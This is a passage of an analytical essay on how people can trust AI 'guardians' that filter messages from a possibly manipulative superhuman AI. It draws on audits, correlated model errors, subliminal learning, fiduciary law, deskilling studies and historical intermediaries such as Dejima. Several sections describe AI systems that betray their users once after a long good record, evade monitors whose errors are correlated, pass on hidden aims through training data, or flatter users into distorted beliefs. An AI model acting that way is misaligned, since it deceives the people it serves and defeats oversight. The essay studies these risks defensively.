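Auditing the doctor's guardian also raises a privacy problem, since it may hold her diary and her patients' records. Bostrom and Shulman suggest inspecting private computers with a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories. Its code could be public so that everyone could verify how it works. Such an inspector could examine the guardian and report only whether it serves anyone else. People would have to trust the inspector too, but its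 designers might be able to keep it simpler than the guardian, because it doesn't have to converse with the source or advise anyone.

### Trusting people who can check

Most people will never audit an AI themselves, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest *human trust-chains*. Each person trusts some authority that can verify that a particular AI is honest and objective. If the different AIs give the same answer, people who trust different authorities can agree on it. The doctor might trust her medical association's engineers, and her brother might trust his trade union's. If each group has verified a different AI and both AIs report that the drug works, they have a common basis for believing it.

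In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that someone can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggests that perhaps the group knew the result even though no single member did. The evidence for a guardian's loyalty might be divided in the same way, with one team checking its chips, another its training data and a third its internal workings.

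Hardwig adds the condition that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the doctor trusts a regulator, the regulator trusts an auditor, and the auditor trusts the company's engineers, who rely on what the guardian says about its own aims. Then nobody in the chain has any independent evidence, however respectable they are. Longer chains are also less reliable. If five people each have to be right about the next, and each is independently right 95 percent of the time, all five are right only 77 percent of the time.

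Hardwig thinks that bias and bad faith matter less among scientific peers, because "they will be found out" by colleagues who can test the arguments. A layperson can spot only the more obvious frauds. A superhuman guardian would have no human peers, so only other AIs could expose its bias or bad faith by testing its arguments.

Shulman therefore suggests comparing AIs trained by rival groups. Computer scientists on the political left and right, for example, could each train a model to make accurate predictions. They could then use interpretability techniques, which examine the inside of a neural network, to find what the model represents as true rather than what pleases its users. If models from opposed parties, countries and religions all gave the same answer, even people who don't understand the technology would have a reason to believe it. Shulman compares this to scientists of different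 religions who all accept plate tectonics. The evidence would be stronger if each side's AI also gave answers that were true but unwelcome to its own supporters, since an AI built to flatter them would be unlikely to do so.

Shulman acknowledges that this would be hardest early on, when people may need it most. One country or company may be so far ahead that others can't assess its AI, and it may refuse to share the model because the model gives it bargaining power. Most voters couldn't understand the code even if they had it. Other groups could build deceptive systems and claim to have followed the same honest procedure. He suggests that the weaker side's models could still cross-examine the stronger one, which would have to register its hypotheses in advance, film its experiments and give consistent answers. The doctor would use a weaker AI, which she has better reasons to trust, to question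 her guardian about the letters it let through. The debate experiments suggest that this might help, but only if the weaker AI checks the answers itself.

### What is left of the usual ways to judge an expert

People had to choose between experts long before there were AIs. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, they can either try to settle the disputed question themselves, which the paper describes as extremely unpromising, or assess the experts' reliability. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records. These were meant for human experts, and most of them help to show who knows more, but the doctor also has to find out whose interests her guardian is serving.

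Arguments are the least useful evidence for a person judging whether her guardian is loyal. Goldman accepts that a novice often can't judge an expert's technical claims, but thinks she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses give them too. A superhuman guardian would give them whether or not it was loyal. If it won an argument with a weaker AI about one of the source's letters, it might have won only because it was cleverer.

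Credentials depend on certifiers who have mastered the subject. No human could certify everything a superhuman guardian does, but humans could certify some facts about its history, such as who trained it and on what data.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has special knowledge. The doctor can check her guardian's old warnings in the same way, once the facts are known. But a disloyal guardian could give excellent warnings for years and betray her only once, on an important vote. A guardian also can't build a track record on digital suffrage, which has no outcomes to check.

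Evidence of bias is the most reliable kind. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that fact without understanding the research. Hardwig thinks laypeople should usually defer to experts, but he allows them to refuse on grounds of bias or bad faith. The doctor can find out who owns her guardian, whether the owner also sells access to the source, and whether the guardian is unusually lenient with the source's letters. She can't look up an aim that the guardian acquired by accident in training, because its owner may not know about it either.

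### When three guardians agree

The remaining item on Goldman's list is agreement, which trust-chains and Shulman's rival laboratories also rely on. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even if there are a thousand of them.

He proves the point with probabilities. Let H be the claim that a letter is honest, and suppose that guardian X endorses it. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would endorse an honest letter divided by the probability that it would endorse a dishonest one. If guardian Y then agrees, the doctor should multiply that figure by

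P(Y agrees | X endorses, H) / P(Y agrees | X endorses, not H).

If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, so she multiplies by 1 and learns nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not the letter is honest. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to object when X is wrong.

Suppose the doctor has three guardians, and each misjudges 10 percent of letters. The table compares independent errors, identical errors, and a mixed case in which all three misjudge the same 5 percent of letters and their other errors are independent.

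| | Independent errors | Mixed case | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| They are wrong, given that all three agree | 0.14% | 5.8% | 10% |

In the mixed case, even a hundred guardians would all be wrong about the same 5 percent of letters. These averages understate the danger, because the source chooses which letters to send. If it can work out which kinds fool all the guardians, it can send only those.

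Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for the doctor, who wants her guardians to be both capable and different from one another. The study measured mistakes rather than disloyalty, but a shared mistake about which letters are harmless would be enough for the source to get a harmful one past the guardians.

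Aims can spread between models too. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, built from the same base model, on those lists. After training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the lists never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

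The doctor should therefore choose guardians with different base models and keep them from training on one another's output. If a guardian shares a base with the source, she should be equally careful about letting it train on the source's letters, since a filter that looks for suspicious wording could miss what the letters pass on. Guardians with different bases can still share errors. Shulman's left-wing and right-wing laboratories would have opposed political interests, so partisan bias is unlikely to explain their agreement. But their models might train on much of the same text, and if the source had written a lot of it, both models could repeat the source's view.

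Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle that agreement without independence is worthless, arguing that it isn't true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement does seem to count in at least one kind of case. Suppose a careful engineer examines ten guardians, picks one and from then on believes whatever it tells her. Her later agreement with it is no further evidence about any particular letter, but her choice is evidence that the guardian is reliable.

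The doctor could also use her guardians as alarms and delay any letter that even one of them objects to. If their errors were independent, a manipulative letter would get past all three only one time in a thousand. But they would also delay about 27 percent of honest letters, and she might soon start ignoring the alarms. An important advantage of this rule over a majority vote is that one loyal guardian can delay a letter even if the other two are working for the source.

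### Who the guardian works for

Evidence about interests stays more reliable than most other evidence, so one way to improve the doctor's position is to change the interests of the company that runs her guardian. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that the law should treat companies that collect people's data as *information fiduciaries*, with a duty of loyalty to those people. Doctors and lawyers already owe such a duty, because the people they serve depend on their skill and can't easily check their work. The same reasoning fits a guardian even better than a social network, because a guardian's purpose is to act for its user.

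Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders. A company funded by advertising earns more when users reveal more and stay online longer, so loyalty to users would conflict with its basic business. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make powerful companies look trustworthy and weaken the case for stronger measures, such as limiting their size or changing how they make money.

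A law could settle the formal conflict, because directors have to obey the law even when that costs shareholders money, but the temptation would remain. Having the doctor pay for the guardian by subscription avoids the conflict over advertising, but not the worse one that arises if the same company also earns money from the source. A rule that no company may run both the guardian and the source would address this more directly than a promise of loyalty, and it is closer to what Khan and Pozen have in mind.

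More recent proposals, including Kapoor and colleagues' fiduciary credentials, deal with AI agents themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) starts from the long-established law on people who act for others. A human agent must be honest, make reasonable efforts to tell the client important facts and admit any breach of duty. The agent must also interpret vague instructions sensibly and sometimes ask what the client meant. AI agents could also be given an overarching duty of loyalty, or be trained to remain uncertain about what their users want so that they ask more often. The doctor's guardian might then ask whether "hold back political letters" covers a medical letter that mentions the vote.

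Noam Kolt, a law professor in Jerusalem, doubts that the usual ways of enforcing such duties will work well on AI. An employer can watch an employee, reward good work and sue over bad work, but an AI agent may act too fast for anyone to watch and make decisions nobody can interpret. Even the duty to disclose is hard to apply, because researchers don't yet know how to establish what information an AI has. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and settle who is liable for the harm they do.

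Under existing law, when a client claims that a human agent hid something, the agent has to show that they disclosed enough. If the law applied this rule to the companies behind guardians, it would be especially useful to the doctor, because she wouldn't have to prove what had gone on inside her guardian. The company would have to produce a record of what the guardian had withheld and when it had told her, and if it couldn't, she would win. That would give companies a strong reason to keep these records and let auditors see them. But she would still need some reason to suspect the guardian before she went to court, and damages wouldn't reverse a vote on digital suffrage.

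## What happens when people depend on the intermediary

The doctor has to suspect her guardian before she can take its maker to court, and that becomes harder the longer she relies on it, even if the guardian is loyal. If it screens her letters well for ten years, she will have had little practice at judging them herself and few chances to see what it kept from her.

The doctor's dependence could take four forms. She may lose the skill of judging the source's letters. She may lose her means of comparison, because everything she could check the guardian against has also passed through it. Whoever runs the guardian may accumulate power, even if every user is satisfied with it. And a society's thinking may come to be shaped by what its filters let through. The doctor can do something about her own skills and comparisons, but the power of whoever runs the guardian and the direction of public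 debate depend on what millions of other people do.

### How a helpful assistant becomes a filter

People can come to depend on an intermediary without anyone planning it. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes imagined an assistant that gives people correct and useful information about daily life, which they can check. They start asking it about things they can't check, and come to trust it more than their friends. They let it summarise the news, until it determines much of what they read and they find it hard to switch to another product. Barnes estimated a 30 percent chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called her numbers "very made-up".

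People who trust an assistant on questions they can check may go wrong by trusting it on questions they can't. An assistant that is always right about train times hasn't shown that it is right about digital suffrage. In the scenario Barnes thought most likely, companies train assistants on users' ratings. Users give the highest ratings to strong arguments for their own side and weak versions of the other side's, so the assistants learn to supply both. In her pessimistic scenario, persuasion becomes so effective that people need filters to stay sane, and groups with different ideologies hardly communicate. She still thought the danger from persuasion was about a tenth of that from AI that fails to share human aims.

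In a 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, the designer Judith Donath describes an assistant that speaks in the user's ear, supplying the name of a half-forgotten acquaintance, an apt remark when conversation flags and better words for a salary negotiation. People learn to pause before speaking to hear the next cue. They could turn the assistant off, but few want to, and talking without it comes to feel like "social nakedness". Donath argues that such persuasive help endangers free will and autonomy even if the assistant aims only to benefit its user.

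Her argument is strongest when users can't tell which of their words and opinions came from the assistant. If the doctor asks her guardian for a polite way to refuse an invitation, the refusal is still hers. But if it suggests the reasons for her vote as well as the wording of her speech, she may later mistake those reasons for her own.

### When experts stop practising

Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They treat the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values, so losing the ability to judge a persuasive letter would clearly count.

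The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres then used the tool for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. In the three months before it was introduced, 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 examinations they did without it. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

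The drop might have another cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence contested, noting that the patients in the two periods differed and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas didn't fall. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that seasonal changes could have affected the comparison because each period lasted only three months.

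A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained.

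The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial is also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. If the loss is temporary, the doctor might recover by not using her guardian for a while, but she would have to deal with the source's letters unaided in the meantime.

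Randomised experiments show a similar effect within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American volunteers solve fraction problems, gave some of the volunteers GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for those who never had it. Part of that gap came from a flaw in how the researchers excluded weak participants. When they corrected the flaw in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap narrowed to 71 percent versus 77 percent, and an increase in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

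How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who hadn't used AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints protect skill, but the groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, which makes it more plausible. A guardian could therefore ask the doctor what a letter leaves out before telling her. But people in the study did easy sums for a quarter of an hour, and nobody knows how ten years of guardianship would affect their skills.

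### Losing the means of comparison

The doctor might notice her skill fading if she could measure it, but she is more likely to judge herself by how well she and her guardian do together. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Those who used the AI scored 0.22 points higher in the middle phase than in the last, on a scale of correct answers per minute. Those who didn't use it scored 0.15 points higher in the last phase than in the middle one. The differences are small, but they suggest that help can make people look more capable than they are.

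Checking beliefs is harder than checking puzzle scores. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements that the user should make herself, or take over decisions and actions that express her values. They call these patterns *disempowerment potential* rather than disempowerment because a conversation rarely shows what the person really values or what happened next.

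Serious cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software. The assistant agreed with users' existing suspicions, for instance that colleagues were conspiring against them, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. Users then built on its agreement.

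In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent they found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions. Some people had sent a partner a message written by the AI, then complained that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

Users also tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential were rated approvingly more often than average. So were those in which people had acted on a distorted belief, but those in which people had taken an action they regretted were rated approvingly much less often. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a guardian, because people can only complain about influence they have noticed. The doctor would need outside information to notice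 it, and her guardian may be filtering that too.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. It covers one company's assistant, and some of the researchers work for that company. Another Claude model scored the conversations. Its scores were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale more than 95 percent of the time, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. The increase they found in these patterns between late 2024 and late 2025 was only among conversations that users had rated, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed. They regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound, since someone who regrets a decision may never tell the assistant.

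### Who gains when millions rely on one guardian

A guardian that barely affects any one person can still give its owner a great deal of power. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on digital suffrage, and one company's guardian serves four million of them. If it makes one in a hundred of its users switch to the side the company favors, 40,000 votes move and the margin changes by 80,000. Nobody would find one person's changed vote suspicious, and 99 users in 100 could truthfully report that the guardian hadn't changed theirs.

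Donath expects owners to use this power. The company learns from every conversation which phrases, tones and moments persuade people best, and it can sell that knowledge. An employer could supply an assistant that helps staff concentrate while quietly encouraging them to work late and stay out of the union. She thinks a few people will be able to pay for a certified independent assistant, and most will take a free, sponsored one. The doctor might be one of the few, but her patients and most other voters would not be.

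Power can also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Sharma and colleagues argue that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work expresses their values less well. If so, such teams would produce a growing share of the economy and culture. For example, a hospital that lets guardians answer its letters will answer more of them than a hospital whose doctors write their own replies, and the second hospital will feel pressure to copy the first.

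### When filters decide where moral argument goes

Wei Dai, whose exchange with Paul Christiano dealt with long manipulative campaigns, also worried about what filters would do to honest people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To spot a colleague whom the source has turned, the doctor's guardian models what that colleague would naturally say, and treats anything far outside that range as suspicious.
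2. Honest people change their minds, so the guardian also has to predict how the colleague's views would develop through his own thinking and his talks with other honest people.
3. If he reaches a view that her guardian wouldn't expect, his own guardian warns him that telling her will make her guardian more likely to block him.
4. Moral progress then depends more on what filters expect and let through than on what people actually think.
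5. If the early models are bad, people can't get together to improve them, because nobody can tell an honest proposal to change a filter from an attack on it.

Christiano prefers to judge messages by their effect on the reader. This would avoid some false accusations, but it still requires predicting where honest argument leads, and Dai thinks nobody knows how to do that.

History suggests he is right to doubt such predictions. A filter based on the views of respectable Pennsylvania Quakers in 1730 would have flagged an attack on slavery, since many leading Quakers owned slaves. The Quakers had a kind of filter, a board that approved members' publications. In 1737 Benjamin Lay published a furious book against slaveholders without the board's approval, and the Quakers publicly disowned him. An AI might predict changes in moral views better than the board did, but it would need some way to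 tell someone like Lay from the many people whose surprising moral views are wrong.

The warning would silence people even if each guardian were fairly tolerant. If the colleague has 200 contacts and his new opinion gives each of their guardians a 5 percent chance of blocking him, he should expect to lose ten contacts by speaking. People already keep quiet for similar reasons, but they can try an idea on one friend first and see how she reacts. With the warning, he would know his expected loss before anybody had heard his argument.

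Whether progress would then follow the filters depends on how the filters learn. In an invented example, the honest messages a community receives support an average move of one point a year towards some moral view, with a standard deviation of one point. The filter is at first centred on no change and passes only messages within one point of its centre. A little under half of the honest messages get through, and these support an average change of only 0.28 points, so progress slows by almost three quarters. If the filter is re-centred each year on the average change it let through the year before, that average rises to 0.48 points in the second year and 0.63 in the third, and eventually reaches one, so the filter delays progress without stopping it.

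But a guardian watching for slow manipulation would treat a steady push in one direction as evidence of a campaign and tighten its limits. The same honest messages could therefore lead one guardian to loosen its limits and another to tighten them. Dai's conclusion seems right for the second kind, which a society that feared the source would have good reasons to choose.

Permanent lock-in needs more than that. The board slowed the argument against slavery but didn't control every press or conversation. Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book, and Lay could still turn up at Quaker meetings and shout. By 1758 the Philadelphia Quakers had begun to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they forbade members to own any. Filters could lock in an error if they covered nearly all communication, relied on similar models and gave people no accepted way to switch them off. Donath's voice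 in the ear would extend their control even to a chat in the hospital corridor.

### Japan's narrow door to Europe

The nearest historical case of a society that dealt with foreign knowledge through one official intermediary is Japan under its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns. They feared that Christianity would give European powers influence over their subjects, so in the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The Dutch were then the only Europeans allowed to trade, and from 1641 the shoguns confined them to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour about the size of two football pitches. One guarded bridge connected it to the city. Several Dutch ships came each year at first, but after 1715 the shoguns limited them to two a year, and for a time to one.

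Everything the Dutch told the government passed through interpreters, who inherited their posts and came from a few Nagasaki families. They worked for the city's governor, but their income came from the trade. The authorities discouraged the Dutch from learning Japanese, so neither side could easily check a translation. When a ship arrived, its captain and the head of the trading post told the interpreters the year's news and discussed with them what to include in a report. The interpreters then wrote a short report in Japanese and had the Dutch sign it, and the governor sent it to Edo.

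The Dutch could mislead the government by choosing what to include in these reports. When an English ship came in 1673 to reopen trade, officials already knew from the Dutch that the English king had married a Portuguese princess. This was true, but the Dutch had a commercial reason to mention it, and the government turned the ship away. News could also arrive late. The government in Edo learned about the French Revolution from the Dutch in 1794, five years after it began and more than a year after the French had executed their king.

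The worst failure came when the interpreters joined the deception. France annexed the Netherlands in 1810, and Britain captured the Dutch base on Java the next year. In 1813 two ships arrived from Java with British orders to take over Dejima. Hendrik Doeff, who ran the post, refused to hand it over. He told the senior interpreters the truth, and together they hid the ships' British origin from the governor. The interpreters would have been in trouble if the truth had come out, and they needed the trade. They still worked for the government, but on this question their interests were closer to Doeff's.

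Japan's government also filtered books. In 1630 it banned Chinese-language books by Jesuit missionaries, including a translation of Euclid's geometry, and inspectors at Nagasaki searched Chinese cargoes for them. The full ban lasted until 1720, when the shogun Yoshimune, who wanted a more accurate calendar, exempted books that didn't preach Christianity. This was a better filter because it judged books by their content rather than their author.

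The most famous success came from people who tested the foreign knowledge themselves. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal in Edo. They saw that its pictures matched the body and the charts they had trained on did not. They decided to translate it with a few friends, though they had no proper dictionary and most of them knew hardly any Dutch. Sugita recalled in old age that they could spend a long spring day on a simple sentence about eyebrows. The translation appeared in 1774 and helped start a movement of "Dutch learning". An interpreter had translated another European anatomy book in the 1680s, but nobody published it until 1772, so the knowledge stayed with the intermediaries for about ninety years.

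The delay led to deaths from smallpox. Edward Jenner described vaccination in 1798, but live vaccine repeatedly failed to survive the long voyage and didn't reach Japan in usable form until 1849. Physicians who had studied Dutch medicine then spread it across much of the country within months. They could do this because earlier translators had trained people outside Nagasaki.

The monopoly benefited the Dutch merchants, the interpreters and the city of Nagasaki. It benefited the shogunate most, because the shogunate decided which lords and scholars heard the news. In 1828 officials arrested the court astronomer for giving maps of Japan to Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician at Dejima, and the astronomer died in prison. In 1852 the Dutch correctly warned that an American fleet would come to demand trade. A few senior officials knew, but they did little to prepare, and most of the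 country was surprised when the ships arrived the next year.

Once other foreigners could trade, people who had depended on one channel were at a disadvantage. Fukuzawa Yukichi, later a celebrated writer, had studied Dutch for years when he visited the new port of Yokohama in 1859. He couldn't read the signs or talk to the merchants, who mostly used English, so he had to start again with a new language.

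The arrangement still gave the shoguns much of what they wanted for two centuries. They got trade, medicine and some warning of foreign wars without a Christian party at home. But both sides were human, which greatly limits the comparison. Dutch merchants were no cleverer than Japanese officials, and no better than the officials' own colleagues at predicting how they would react. Sugita's group learned to read Dutch anatomy in about three years, whereas the doctor might never catch up with the source. The shogunate could also have expelled the few Dutchmen on Dejima whenever it liked. The case is better evidence about the intermediaries, who gained from staying necessary, than about the danger of a superhuman sender.

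### A filter that people choose

Some communities choose to adopt a filter, rather than having a government impose one as in Japan. Many Haredi Jews, who are strictly Orthodox, avoid the open internet because they believe it would harm their families' religious life. In Israel, mobile companies have sold "kosher" phones since the mid-2000s under an arrangement with a rabbinical committee. These phones lack internet access and can't call numbers the committee has blocked. People who need the internet for work often use filtering software that follows rabbis' standards, and some schools admit children only if their parents' devices are approved.

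Most users accept the aim, but they disagree about who should control the filter. Critics have complained that the committee's list blocked help lines as well as objectionable services. Kosher phones have recognisable numbers, and people who switched to an ordinary phone used to lose theirs, so the neighbours could tell. In 2022 Israel's communications minister tried to let people keep their numbers when they switched, and leading rabbis objected that this would undermine the arrangement. They had a point, because a filter that anyone can leave unnoticed gives a community less protection. But people who can leave only by risking a child's school place haven't fully chosen to stay. A town that adopted a common guardian against the source would face the same dispute, even if nearly everyone wanted protection.

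### Keeping a way out

The obvious protection against a powerful intermediary is to add a second one. Edo also collected news from Chinese merchants in Nagasaki and through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, so it could check some of what the Dutch reported. For the doctor, a second guardian helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's, which similar training makes less likely. It also has to see her original mail, because if it receives only what the first guardian passed on, it has no way to discover that a letter is missing, even if it can criticise the summaries.

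She could also have people inspect what the guardian withholds. Suppose it blocks 200 letters a year, 20 of them wrongly, and a panel reads 20 of the 200 at random. The panel has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the guardian wrongly blocks a single crucial letter, the panel has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. Such audits are much better at catching frequent mistakes than a rare betrayal. They also expose the panel to the letters most likely to manipulate someone, and a clever source might write some of them to influence the panel itself. It would help if panel members served briefly, read few letters from the same campaign and had no power to relax the filter themselves.

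Medicine offers the clearest proposals for keeping human skills. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish researchers replied that their work was only "hypothesis-generating" and that better trials should come first. Pooled trials suggest that AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, so a clinic that switched it off for practice one day in ten would lose about 0.8 points on average, all among that day's patients. If simulated examinations preserved the skill equally well, doctors could practise on them and avoid this loss.

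The doctor could practise on old letters about drugs whose results are now known. She would write down her judgement before seeing the guardian's, then compare both with what happened. This would maintain her skill and let her measure the guardian's skill independently. For politics, she could use letters about past votes, which would at least let her practise with little at stake.

Her permission for the guardian to block letters could lapse after two years unless she renewed it, which would force her to decide again. The question of renewal should not go through the guardian. Dejima shows how fixed terms can fail to reduce dependence. For most of the period, the Japanese required the Dutch to replace the head of the trading post every year, but the interpreters stayed for life and passed their positions to their sons, so each new head depended on people who had been there for decades. Similarly,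 changing the company that supplies the guardian achieves little if the new company uses the same underlying model. The source would know when the old permission ran out, so the new guardian should start before the old one stops.

A right to switch guardians requires access to the old guardian's records as well as permission to cancel. The doctor's guardian holds years of her letters and decisions, and a rival without them would serve her badly at first. The law could require the company to hand over the complete record in a usable form, including blocked letters. But the record would describe the person she became with the old guardian's help, so a new guardian that learned from it could carry on the old one's influence. She might also give the new guardian her diaries from before she had the old one, so that it could learn what she was like then.

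Few people will use such a right if they never practise using it. The doctor could spend one week each year with a different guardian, when no important vote was near. She would see which letters the new guardian let through and how much trouble the change caused. If she couldn't manage the week, she would find out while her old guardian was still working and she had time to do something about it.
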